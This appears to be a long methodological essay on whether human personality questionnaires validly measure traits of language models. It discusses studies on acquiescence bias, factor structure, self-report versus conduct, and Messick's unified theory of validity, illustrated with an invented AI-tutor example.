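Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google trained further to follow instructions. Every base model failed, and the results of the instruction-trained models improved with size. Five of the 18 models reached the required gap of 0.40.

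The links to other constructs followed the same pattern. In PaLM-family models with at least 62 billion parameters, agreeableness scores were related to aggression scores much as they are in people. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security. In the larger instruction-trained models, the correlation between openness and self-rated creativity ranged from 0.59 to 0.84.

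Serapio-García and colleagues counted such a correlation as a success if it matched or exceeded the one reported for people. Counting correlations stronger than the human ones as successes is hard to defend, because a network predicts the strength of a relation as well as its direction. A relation much stronger in models than in people suggests that something else produces it. A model that has learned the stereotype of a conscientious person would connect conscientiousness with achievement more tightly than people do, because people are often inconsistent.

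Serapio-García and colleagues had validated questionnaires only against other questionnaires, so they added a writing task. They wrote 2,250 prompts, each combining a biography with adjectives and qualifiers such as "extremely" that set a trait at one of nine levels. Given these prompts, four models answered the IPIP-NEO and wrote social media updates. A program that estimates personality from text then rated the updates. Questionnaire scores and text ratings correlated 0.67 on average across the four models, compared with 0.38 reported for people.

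But the same prompt influenced both measures. If the trait level in the prompt correlates 0.9 with the questionnaire score and 0.75 with the text rating, and nothing else connects the two, the score and the rating will correlate 0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68. These figures are invented but realistic. In the experiment that varied one trait at a time, the requested level correlated at least 0.80 with the score for eleven of the twelve models. In the writing task, it correlated between 0.68 and 0.82 with the text ratings, depending on the model. The comparison is rough, because four fifths of the prompts targeted some other trait, but the 0.67 correlation could easily arise even if the models had no disposition except to comply with the prompt.

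A more informative analysis would hold the prompt fixed and test whether runs with higher agreeableness scores produce more agreeable text. Without such a result, the developer learns little from the questionnaire that isn't already in the prompt. For example, if the developer instructs the tutor to be extremely kind, a high agreeableness score confirms that the instruction affected the questionnaire answers.

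Li and colleagues tested a different network, the Technology Acceptance Model, in which people intend to use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Four models and 248 people rated 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations on a scale from 1 to 7. Li and colleagues report that the answers generally met their criteria for validity, apart from some of Llama 2's, and that GPT-4o and Llama 3 did better than the older models from the same companies.

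All thirteen statements were positively worded, so a model that happened to answer 7 first and then kept giving high numbers would have scored high on every item. This cannot fully explain the results, because items for the same construct correlated more strongly than items for different constructs. The method still cannot distinguish an attitude toward recommendations from consistency with an arbitrary first answer.

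The relations between the constructs also differed from the human ones. In people, ease of use predicted the intention to buy much more strongly (a coefficient of 0.65) than usefulness did (0.22). In all four models, usefulness was the stronger predictor, with coefficients for GPT-4o of 0.46 for usefulness and 0.30 for ease of use. Li and colleagues treat the result as a match because all the coefficients were positive and statistically significant. That is a weak standard for a network, since many theories predict that people buy more from a shop they find useful and easy to use.

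### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate a trait's contribution to a correlation from that of the method used to measure it. The tester measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods that differ as much as possible, and puts all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

The matrix below contains invented figures for a set of assistants being considered as tutors. A stands for agreeableness and E for extraversion. 1 and 2 mark two questionnaires that the assistants answer, and R marks people's ratings of the assistants' conversations. Reliabilities are in brackets.

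| | A1 | E1 | A2 | E2 | AR | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.94) | | | | | |
| E1 | 0.48 | (0.94) | | | | |
| A2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | (0.94) | | | |
| E2 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.48 | (0.94) | | |
| AR | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | (0.55) | |
| ER | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.25 | (0.55) |

Campbell and Fiske require that scores for the same trait from two different methods correlate clearly above zero. This correlation should be stronger than the one between different traits measured by different methods. It should also be stronger than the one between different traits measured by the same method, which is the requirement that measures most often fail. Finally, the traits should show a similar pattern of correlations with one another across methods.

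Agreeableness on one questionnaire correlates 0.88 with agreeableness on the other and 0.48 with extraversion. The gap of 0.40 would just pass the test that Serapio-García and colleagues set, so a developer who looked only at the two questionnaires would be satisfied. But agreeableness on the first questionnaire correlates only 0.12 with people's ratings of agreeableness, compared with 0.48 with extraversion on the same questionnaire. An assistant's score therefore depends far more on how the assistant answers questionnaires than on anything people notice in its conversations.

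Serapio-García and colleagues used this matrix with the IPIP-NEO and the BFI as the two methods. All five same-trait correlations were the strongest in their rows and columns in four models: Flan-PaLM 62B and 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. But the two questionnaires are hardly different methods, since the same model rates itself on a similar scale under the same biography in both.

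A language model rating another model's transcripts might share its habits in filling in rating scales, which a human rater does not. Contreras had three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate the same replies that people rated. Model and human ratings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.51. On the trait he calls responsiveness, however, self-reports correlated 0.53 with model ratings and only 0.18 with human ratings. The association with model ratings remained after he controlled for the replies' length, formatting and enthusiasm.

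The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant in one uncorrected test (p = 0.04), and with 25 models Contreras could not rule out that a single factor explained all three measures. Still, the difference is a reason to be careful with studies that check a model's self-report against another model's judgment, because both may reflect the same learned idea of what a good assistant is like.

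### Questionnaires in the training data

The IPIP-NEO and the BFI have been public for decades. Web pages and articles list their items, the trait each item measures, and how the traits correlate in people, so a model has probably been trained on some of this material. Correlations between a model's scores on the two questionnaires could then come from its knowledge of the tests, just as a job applicant who had studied the scoring key could give consistent answers.

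Meyer and colleagues found a difference that might reflect such exposure. They compared each model's profiles from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and found them further apart on tests of risk preference than on personality questionnaires. The average bias behind the discrepancy was 0.51 for risk and 0.30 for personality. They suggest that training data contains more about personality questionnaires, and how people answer them, than about risk tests. They make clear that this is speculation, since the two sets of tests differ in many other respects.

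Familiarity with the tests cannot explain all the results. It should help a model reproduce the human pattern of five distinct traits, but several studies found that models fail to do so. Models evidently do not need to know a questionnaire to describe themselves consistently, since Contreras also obtained consistent answers to questions he had just written, which no model could have memorized. The same groups of items emerged when he split his data in half.

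Researchers could test for contamination by rewording the items and recomputing the correlations. A drop in the correlations would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model had relied on memorized items, or only that its answers are sensitive to wording, which researchers already know. New items about assistants' behavior would avoid this problem, but they would lack the evidence from human respondents that made the old questionnaires attractive.

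### Contradictory answers

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had filled it in online. The models often agreed with opposite statements, describing themselves as both introverted and extraverted. The researchers measured this as the average scored answer to forward-keyed items minus the average scored answer to reverse-keyed items. The difference centres on zero in people, but it was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two models, on a scale that spans four points. GPT-4's difference was larger than that of 89 percent of people, which is unusual but within the human range.

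In the notation of Meyer and colleagues, the difference equals $2b$, where $b$ is the respondent's bias toward high numbers. For the invented tutor, the difference is only 0.04.

Meyer and colleagues devised a test for a whole group of respondents. They take each respondent's average raw answer to the forward-keyed items and to the reverse-keyed items and correlate the two averages. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree with "I worry about things" will reject "I keep my cool", and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in their tendency to choose high numbers, it will be positive. With equal amounts of the two kinds of variance it would be zero. When the scales are long enough for noise to be negligible, the share of the variance due to bias is

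$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_\theta^2$ are the variances of the bias and the trait and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two averages. Among 20,993 people, $\rho$ lay between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among the 56 models it lay between +0.61 and +0.81.

A tendency to agree can produce excellent reliability. Suppose ten forward-keyed items correlate at 0.5 with each other only because some respondents tend to choose higher numbers than others. Then

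$$\alpha = \frac{10 \times 0.5}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} = 0.91,$$

which most psychologists would accept without hesitation, although the items measure nothing about the trait.

Now the tester replaces five of the items with reverse-keyed ones. The raw answers stay as they were, because the tendency ignores what the items are about. But the scorer subtracts the answers to the five new items from 6, and this turns every correlation between a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item from 0.5 into −0.5. Ten items form 45 pairs. In 20 pairs both items have the same keying, and in 25 they do not, so

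$$\bar r = \frac{20 \times 0.5 - 25 \times 0.5}{45} = -0.056, \qquad \alpha = \frac{10 \times (-0.056)}{1 + 9 \times (-0.056)} \approx -1.11.$$

No real reliability can be negative, since it is a share of variance. A negative alpha means that the scored items work against each other. The same tendency to agree raises five of them and lowers the other five, so the total varies less than it would if the items were unrelated. The result depends only on the keying:

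| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | −0.48 |
| 5 | −1.11 |

A developer could therefore make the same meaningless answers look highly reliable or very unreliable by choosing different items. Meyer and colleagues observed nearly this pattern across 29 tests of personality and risk preference. Tests with a larger proportion of reverse-keyed items had lower average correlations between items, and this relation was much stronger in language models (r = −0.95) than in people (r = −0.41). The models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on tests with few or no reverse-keyed items and fell to −0.52 on one balanced test.

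The same calculation supports Serapio-García and colleagues. The IPIP-NEO is close to balanced, with 40 to 60 percent of each trait's items reverse-keyed, but their instruction-trained PaLM models still had reliabilities in the middle to high 0.90s across prompts. Agreement alone could not have produced these figures. When a biography makes such a model portray a kind character, the model apparently agrees with the kind statements and rejects the unkind ones. The ten-item scale in the tutor example has four reverse-keyed items, so a high alpha on it would also rule out agreement as the main cause.

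Contradictory answers are partly a feature of weaker models. Among the 46 open-source models that Meyer and colleagues tested, bias fell slightly with size, but not significantly for any trait. The ten commercial models were less biased, and their median bias for agreeableness and conscientiousness matched the human median. Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still gave noticeably different profiles on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Results from GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 probably exaggerate how much a current assistant contradicts itself.

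The method of Meyer and colleagues counts a habit of choosing socially approved answers as part of the trait, so removing the bias would not leave a pure trait. Their figure of 81 to 90 percent for bias leaves at most 10 to 19 percent for the trait and this habit together.

### Five traits or fewer

According to the Big Five network, the five traits are distinct. Psychologists check this with factor analysis, a family of methods for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated items. In people, items for each trait correlate with one another and only weakly with items for other traits.

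Sühr and colleagues found no such pattern in the BFI-2 answers of any of their three models. GPT-4 came closest, with some groups of items in roughly the right places. They also fitted the five-trait theory to the answers and measured the fit with the comparative fit index, for which 1 is perfect and 0.95 or more is acceptable. The index was 0.53 or 0.58 for GPT-4, depending on whether its context included its earlier answers, and between 0.24 and 0.36 for the other two.

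Human answers to a similar questionnaire reached a fit of only 0.71 when Sühr and colleagues tested the same simple theory. A version that gives each trait three parts and adds a tendency to agree fits human answers acceptably or nearly so, but the calculation for this version did not reach a solution for any model's answers. This failure is weaker evidence than the lack of visible groups, because Sühr and colleagues had only 100 personas for 60 items, which makes such fits unstable.

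Cronbach's alpha was high, averaging between 0.85 and 0.94 for Llama 2 and GPT-4, even though the theory that would justify interpreting it as reliability did not fit. Sühr and colleagues suggest that Serapio-García and colleagues may have found better results because their test, the IPIP-NEO, is much longer than the BFI-2, or because their model, PaLM, is better at simulating the variety of human personalities.

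In the more recent comparison of 244 models, Zierahn and colleagues report that four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. They had first checked five inventories for content validity and found that the original items were inadequate for language models, though adapted items could be adequate. The traits merged even though the study used the best of the five inventories. Contreras likewise cites Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg's *Cognitive phantoms in large language models through the lens of latent variables* (2025) among studies in which models failed to reproduce the trait structure found in humans.

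If the traits merge, an agreeableness score of 4.4 may reflect almost nothing specific to agreeableness. An assistant that scored high on it would also score high on nearly every other desirable trait. Contreras found something similar with his own items. The broadest of his five factors, responsiveness, drew on 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour his items covered, and he describes it as a general "good assistant" factor. None of his five factors correlated reliably with any of the Big Five.

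### Self-descriptions and conduct

For the tutoring service, the most important laws connect the score to what the assistant does. Contreras found low correlations between self-reports and people's ratings, which count against such laws in models from 2026. The rated replies came from 20 everyday prompts, which each model answered five times.

Disagreement among the raters does not explain this result. They agreed best about guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse doubtful requests, yet the models' self-reported guardedness correlated −0.14 with the ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below the average for the models, but people rated it far above average. Claude Opus 4.6's was much below average, and people rated it slightly above.

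Contreras also used measures that need no raters. Models that called themselves verbose were barely more likely to write longer replies (r = 0.12). They were somewhat more likely to offer further help that the user had not requested (r = 0.35). This was the only one of these measures to give a clear positive result, and only marginally so.

Contreras wrote both statements for the models to rate and short scenarios with four possible responses, covering the same kinds of behaviour. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. These results would fail the first requirement of a multitrait-multimethod matrix, that different measures of the same trait correlate, even before anyone looked at the models' replies.

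Earlier studies had found a similar gap with human questionnaires, possibly because the Big Five were the wrong traits for a chat assistant. Contreras wrote items about behaviour that varies among assistants, and the gap remained. He concludes that self-report and conduct are largely unrelated in current models, and suggests that training shapes how models describe themselves without making their conduct match. His 20 prompts were general requests, so a narrower questionnaire about teaching might still predict how assistants teach. The developer could test this by having people rate transcripts of lessons, but would then have much less need for the questionnaire.

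### Human constructs and model constructs

Part of the human network carries over to language models. When a prompt supplies a character, some instruction-trained models give answers about agreeableness, aggression, values and creativity that are related roughly as they are in people. The studies that found this used models from 2024 or earlier and mostly compared self-ratings with other self-ratings. When separate models from 2026 are compared with one another, the five traits merge, answering habits account for most of the differences, and self-reports barely predict behavior.

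Psychologists have a formal condition for carrying a test from one group to another, called measurement invariance. Let $X$ be the answers, $W$ the trait and $V$ the group a respondent belongs to. A test is invariant if

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

for all values, where $F$ is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, two respondents with the same level of the trait should be equally likely to give any pattern of answers, whichever group they come from. Psychologists check this even when they translate a questionnaire or give it in another country. Sühr and colleagues could not carry out the full comparison between people and models, because it presupposes that the theory fits each group separately, and it fitted none of the models.

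Psychologists built their nomological network from human constructs and human measures. Sühr and colleagues also conclude that a network built for language models might consist of entirely different constructs, and write that "it is not even clear" that the two sets have any constructs in common. A language model could have a stable trait that deserves the name "personality" but is otherwise unrelated to human personality, and a human questionnaire would not measure that trait.

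The researchers do not claim that the two sets are separate, and their data do not show it. A questionnaire could fail the test because models have no agreeableness, because they have it but the questionnaire does not measure it, or because the researchers chose the wrong respondents. After such a failure, even if psychologists know that agreeable people are patient with children, the developer cannot infer that an assistant with a score of 4.4 will be patient with pupils, because no one has established that a model's score has the same place in a network as a person's.

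## Messick's unified validity and its sources of evidence

Psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s treated content, criterion-related and construct validity as separate kinds, each suited to different tests. A school examination needed content validity, an employment test needed a correlation with job performance, and a personality questionnaire needed construct validity. Under this scheme the tutor's developer could have experts approve the ten agreeableness items, or report one favourable correlation, and call the questionnaire valid. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, objected that testers could pick whatever evidence suited them and ignore negative findings (Lauwaert, *On Validity*).

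In 1989 Messick replaced the separate kinds of validity with one concept. He defined validity as an "integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory "support the adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions based on test scores". The definition covers both what the developer concludes from the score of 4.4 and what they do because of it.

### Interpretation and use

Messick explained in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of a score's meaning, which depends on the respondent and the setting as well as the items. Content and criterion evidence count only if they contribute to that meaning. Experts' approval of the items helps to show what range of behaviour the score covers. A correlation with pupils' ratings helps if it makes sense given what the questionnaire and the ratings each measure.

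Messick uses "score" for any summary of consistent performance, and he allows scores to describe groups, situations and objects as well as persons. One can therefore apply his account to a chat assistant without first deciding whether it has a mind, whereas the causal account requires the measured attribute to exist. A developer who calls the assistant "agreeable" still has to justify that word.

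Messick crosses two distinctions, between interpretation and use and between evidence and consequences. The table gives his four cells, with the tutoring example added.

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Construct validity: does the 4.4 reflect agreeableness? | Construct validity, plus relevance and utility: does agreeableness matter in a tutor, and is the questionnaire worth its cost? |
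| Consequences | Construct validity, plus value implications: what does the label "agreeable" suggest to people? | All of these, plus social consequences: what happens to the pupils? |

Construct validity appears in every cell, and Messick calls the table a "progressive matrix" because the required evidence grows from one cell to the next. Trait labels have value implications that are easy to overlook. "Agreeable" sounds like praise, but another researcher might call the assistant compliant based on the same ten answers, and a developer would hesitate to choose a compliant tutor. Messick recommends examining scores from several value perspectives and testing the rival interpretations they suggest. He also recommends comparing a proposed use with alternatives, such as training people instead of selecting them. The developer could instead write better instructions for any of the thirty candidates,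 or judge them by sample lessons.

### Two threats and six aspects

Messick describes two ways a score can misrepresent a construct, and he thinks both affect every test. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out important parts of the construct. For example, the ten agreeableness items are mostly about sympathy and interest in people, and none concerns trust or how the assistant behaves when it disagrees with someone.

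Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct reliably affects the scores. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when difficult wording lowers poor readers' marks in a test of subject knowledge. It can also make a test too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. A published questionnaire in a language model's training data resembles the familiar passage. The bias toward high numbers that Meyer and colleagues measured is also construct-irrelevant variance.

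Whether an influence on a test score is irrelevant depends on the construct. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader construct of "mathematical power". Similarly, a chat assistant's trained politeness is part of agreeableness if agreeableness means treating people pleasantly, but it contaminates the score if agreeableness means concern for their interests. The developer has to choose a definition before looking at the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever one makes the questionnaire look better.

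To organise the evidence, Messick distinguishes six aspects of construct validity.

| Aspect | What the tester examines | Question for the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items are relevant and representative | Do the ten items cover agreeableness toward pupils? |
| Substantive | Whether respondents use the processes that the theory assumes | How does the assistant arrive at its ratings? |
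| Structural | Whether the scoring fits the structure of the construct | Is one average of ten ratings justified? |
| Generalizability | Whether the meaning holds across tasks, settings, groups and occasions | Does the 4.4 hold under the tutoring prompt? |
| External | Whether scores relate to other measures and to criteria as expected | Do readers of its lessons find the assistant agreeable? |
| Consequential | Value implications and the effects of using the scores | Do pupils benefit from the choice? |

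The structural aspect is the least obvious. In an average, a high rating on one item makes up for a low rating on another, so the tutor's perfect score for not insulting people offsets its 3.5 on feeling others' emotions. If a good tutor needs a minimum level on each quality, the developer should set a separate threshold for each instead of using the average.

### The five sources in the Standards

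The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which set out professional expectations for tests. The 2014 edition defines validity as how well theory and evidence support an interpretation of scores "for proposed uses of tests". It lists five sources of evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. These correspond closely to Messick's aspects, although generalizability has no separate entry.

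The 2014 edition is due for replacement. It has been free to read since March 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the revision committee that June. The programme of AERA's 2026 annual meeting still invited members' input, so the 2014 edition was current at that point.

Lin applies the five sources to language models and argues that more ambitious claims require more evidence. The examples in the table are invented.

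| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The model sorts pupils' messages by tone. | Accuracy against a criterion, stability across prompts |
| Behavioural characterization | The assistant is agreeable. | Evidence for the construct, and control of the testing conditions |
| Human simulation | The assistant answers as teachers would. | Also a match with human data that survives changes of format and population |
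| Cognitive modelling | The assistant's workings explain how teachers show patience. | Also evidence that its internal processes are informative about human ones |

The developer wants to characterize behaviour, so accuracy on some task is not enough. Lin calls the approach a dual-validity framework because it adds the experimental tradition to the psychometric one. Experimenters ask whether a manipulation caused a change (internal validity), whether the effect holds elsewhere (external validity), whether the manipulation and outcome represent the intended constructs, and whether the statistics support the conclusion.

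Both traditions matter for language models because researchers often treat the same answers as a measurement and as the result of an experiment. Suppose the developer adds a line telling the assistant to be patient, and its score rises from 4.4 to 4.7. The instruction may have caused the rise, but so may the longer prompt or an unannounced model update between the two tests. Repeating the questionnaire does not show which of these caused it. With a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, 1,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.016, but only for one system under one prompt. Lin warns against analysing such runs as 1,000 participants.

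Evidence from content requires items that sample the whole construct and that the model interprets as intended. Lin finds that some studies use a single moral dilemma to represent all ethical reasoning. Deciding how much to explain in the prompt is harder than adding items. A model tested for risk aversion may calculate expected values instead if the prompt gives too little explanation, and its answers may show only that it follows instructions if the prompt gives too much. Zierahn and colleagues checked the content of five inventories before using one, which is more than most researchers do.

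Researchers supply evidence about internal structure more often, and it is usually unfavourable to human questionnaires. Lin describes more promising results from measures designed for language models. One method infers a model's values from the text it writes, and the resulting profiles largely reproduce the circular arrangement in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Another offers choices between actions in concrete scenarios, and on that test agreeableness was strongly and negatively related to the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. A poor structure may therefore mean that the test is unsuitable rather than that the model has no traits.

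On relations to other variables, Lin adds two results about agreeableness to the evidence from convergent studies. In task-based conversations, chatbots' self-reported traits generally had little relation to the traits users perceived, but agreeableness was a consistent exception. In simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority orders the participant to give someone electric shocks, models prompted to be highly agreeable refused much earlier than models with no personality prompt. Lin presents this as a reversal of the expected relation, which it is if agreeableness means going along with requests. If agreeableness means reluctance to hurt people, however, early refusal would be expected.

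Evidence about consequences would show what happens when people act on the scores. For now, Lin worries most that researchers may mistake a stereotype in the training data for a stable trait of the model. The tutor's developer would need to compare pupils taught by high-scoring and low-scoring assistants.

### How the answers arise

Messick thought that direct study of the processes behind test answers might be the most illuminating evidence. Psychologists record test-takers' eye movements, time parts of the task or ask them to think aloud, to check whether they use the process that the interpretation assumes. A woman may agree that she sympathizes with others' feelings because she remembers how she reacts to people in distress. Or she may know that kind people agree with such statements and want to seem kind. She gives the same rating either way, but it reveals much about her sympathy only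 in the first case.

Lin uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for the equivalent problem in language models, where a different process from the assumed one generates the answer. Lin compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues in its handler's posture.

One of Lin's examples comes from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did badly on most such tests but outscored both people and GPT-4 on one about faux pas, in which a speaker causes offence without knowing an important fact. The model tended to answer that characters did not know things, regardless of the story. When the researchers added stories that implied the speaker did know, its answers did not change accordingly. GPT-4 had the opposite problem.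 It could identify whether a character more likely knew or did not know, but it did not give a definite answer when asked directly whether the character knew.

The researchers exposed Llama 2's shortcut by finding items on which the shortcut and the real ability lead to different answers. The developer could similarly have the assistant choose between equally flattering descriptions, such as "patient" and "well organised". A habit of giving socially approved answers would not favour either description, but knowledge of how agreeable people describe themselves would still favour "patient". The test would therefore rule out only one of the rival explanations.

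Lin argues that language models produce text about psychological constructs through statistical pattern matching, not through the evaluative or emotional processes that define those constructs. This argument is more convincing for anxiety than for agreeableness. Anxiety in people presupposes a lasting self and a body that can be harmed, and nobody has established that language models have either. Agreeableness is largely a way of treating others, which does not obviously require any particular inner process. Knowing that a model predicts the next word also does not settle how it arrives at an answer, since the prediction might depend on something inside the model that also affects how it treats users.

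Researchers can remove or alter parts of a model and observe what changes, which is impossible with people. If altering one component made the assistant rate itself as less sympathetic and also made it less gentle with pupils, its self-rating and its behavior would probably have a common source. Serapio-García, Contreras, Meyer and their colleagues compared outputs only with other outputs, so they could not test for a common source in this way.

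### The MindShift study

*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the MMPI is "a valid tool for assessing personality traits in large language models". The study used a version with 567 true-or-false statements and scored 15 scales for traits such as anxiety, depression and cynicism.

They gave each model 100 short character descriptions, first alone and then with a sentence or two added about a trait. For each trait they wrote strong, weak and opposite versions of the addition. The strong version for obsessiveness describes a person haunted by "compulsions such as counting and saving unimportant things". Each model answered the inventory in 45 further conditions for each character.

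In large models trained to follow instructions, strong additions to the prompt raised the score on the intended scale in 98 to 100 percent of cases, and opposite additions lowered it in 95 to 97 percent. Smaller models were about 2 percentage points less accurate. Alpha was mostly around 0.8, similar to its value for people.

Vasiliuk and colleagues also used MMPI scales that detect untrustworthy answers. One identifies respondents who answer "true" regardless of content, and based on it they excluded a version of Falcon 7B that answered "true" 96 percent of the time. Another identifies inconsistent answers to related statements. Alphas were robust for models that scored below 80 on this scale, the traditional limit for people, and the researchers judged results above 80 untrustworthy.

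Few questionnaires for language models have such checks, and they are a strength of the study. But a model that plays an assigned character perfectly would pass them all and have high alphas. The evidence supports the claim that MMPI scales reflect the character a prompt asks for, but it does not show that they measure traits of the model. Vasiliuk and colleagues write in their introduction that language models "lack intrinsic psychological traits". On Messick's account, a tester may have good evidence for one of these interpretations and almost none for the other.

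The scores also have a different meaning from human MMPI scores. For each scale, Vasiliuk and colleagues converted the raw score $x$ to

$$T = 50 + 10 \times \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across answers from 41 language models. A depression score of 50 therefore means average for these models and their assigned characters. It does not mean that the model answers like an average person, and 70 does not have its clinical meaning. If the researchers converted the inconsistency scale in the same way, the human limit of 80 does not carry over either.

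| Source of evidence | What the study offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Scales chosen because they are easier to interpret; a language model's ranking of the added descriptions | A check that the items make sense for a model, which has no health concerns or family problems |
| Response processes | Nothing | An account of how models arrive at "true" or "false" |
| Internal structure | Alpha and the consistency scales | A test of whether the 15 scales measure distinct traits |
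| Relations to other variables | Response to prompts; correlations with benchmark behaviour | A different kind of measure of the same traits |
| Consequences | A statement on ethics and possible misuse | Evidence about what happens when people use the scores |

Only the correlations with behaviour use evidence from beyond the inventory and the prompts. Models with higher defensiveness scores gave longer answers on two question-answering benchmarks, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.81. Models with higher depression scores changed their answers more often when the question was phrased more rudely or politely, with a correlation of 0.78 on one benchmark but no such relation on the other. The reported p-values imply a sample of about eleven models. With 18 scales (15 for traits and three for truthfulness), two benchmarks and two kinds of behaviour, there are 72 possible correlations, so three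 or four could be significant at the 0.05 level by chance.

The findings would also be hard to interpret even if they held up, because no theory of defensiveness predicts longer answers to quiz questions. Vasiliuk and colleagues acknowledge that no definitive standard exists for how a model should respond to such tests.

### Whether consequences belong to validity

Messick counts a test's harmful effects against its validity only if they come from underrepresentation or irrelevant variance. If the test describes people correctly and the result is still harmful, he regards the harm as a problem of social policy.

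If pupils learn less from AI tutors with high agreeableness scores, the questionnaire may have ignored willingness to correct people, in which case the poor results reveal a fault in the measurement. Or the questionnaire may have measured agreeableness correctly, and agreeable tutors let mistakes stand. In that case, the developer should stop selecting for agreeableness but has no reason to doubt the scores.

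In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that one concept cannot cover both what a test score means and whether someone should use it for a given purpose. He treats these as separate questions and holds that strong evidence on one cannot make up for weak evidence on the other. For example, a perfect match between a biology examination and the syllabus does not show that schools should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail, and evidence that the examination encourages pupils to stay in school does not show that it measures biology. Cizek borrows a medical example from William Mehrens, who points out that whether a raised PSA reading accurately indicates prostate cancer is a separate issue from the consequences of treatment.

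Cizek would reserve "validity" for the meaning of scores and call the rest justification of use. He lists consequences, costs, alternatives to testing and fairness as the evidence for justification, and suggests borrowing methods from programme evaluation, which assesses the worth of public programmes. He claims that nobody has produced the integrated judgment that Messick's definition requires.

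He admits that consequences occasionally reveal something about what scores mean. In an experiment that Robert Guion described, men packed golf balls more slowly than women because the assembly line was too close for people with longer arms. The men's failure rate showed that arm length was affecting a test of packing speed.

Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, replies that the intended use determines which evidence about meaning a tester needs. A test of phonics and vocabulary might be adequate for some purposes, but researchers could not use it as a reading test to compare phonics-only teaching with other methods, because it leaves out comprehension. She blames Messick's table for the idea that the columns for interpretation and use can be separated. She answers that Cizek finds no integrated judgment because he looks for it in a single publication rather than in a programme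 of research, such as the studies of IQ tests in special education.

Shepard also argues from law and public expectation. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select workers for better jobs. The tests disadvantaged Black applicants, and the company had no evidence that the tests were related to job performance. The court held that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Shepard thinks psychologists taught courts and the public to understand validity in this broad sense, and that narrowing the word now would be misleading.

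Part of this dispute is about vocabulary, since Cizek agrees that someone must examine consequences and Shepard agrees that the cost of a test is not a matter of validity. Cizek's two questions are a useful check on the developer, who might otherwise treat a good alpha as sufficient reason to choose the tutor. Shepard's point about use is especially strong for language models, because an assistant may present a different persona under the tutoring prompt, whereas a person who takes a personality test before starting a job remains the same person afterwards. The developer therefore cannot establish even what the 4.4 means without specifying how the service will use the assistant.

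### How much evidence is enough

Messick describes validation as a continuing process and does not say when a tester may stop. Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, observed that this lets practitioners stop wherever they like. Test manuals mention a little of each kind of evidence without weighing it. Because Messick's scheme begins with the meaning of scores and adds values and consequences later, typical studies never reach the consequences. Shepard's example is the school readiness test, which schools used to hold children back from kindergarten for a year. Comparative studies found that the extra year had no academic benefit and did some emotional harm, but testers did not consider those findings relevant to validity.

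Messick requires convergent and discriminant evidence but no other particular form, and he lets a tester make up for a missing form by strengthening the others. He sets no threshold, but anyone who omits one of the six aspects must argue that the omission is defensible. Vasiliuk and colleagues do not meet this requirement, since they give no reason for leaving out response processes.

Lin is stricter and asks for evidence from all five sources when the respondent is a language model. This seems right, particularly for response processes. Psychologists who have not studied how people answer a questionnaire can still assume that people understand it much as they do, and can remember answering similar questions themselves. Researchers have no comparable starting point for a language model. Lin also asks researchers to establish reliability before making strong claims about constructs, and to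 establish constructs before making strong claims about causes, but gives no numerical threshold for completing any stage.

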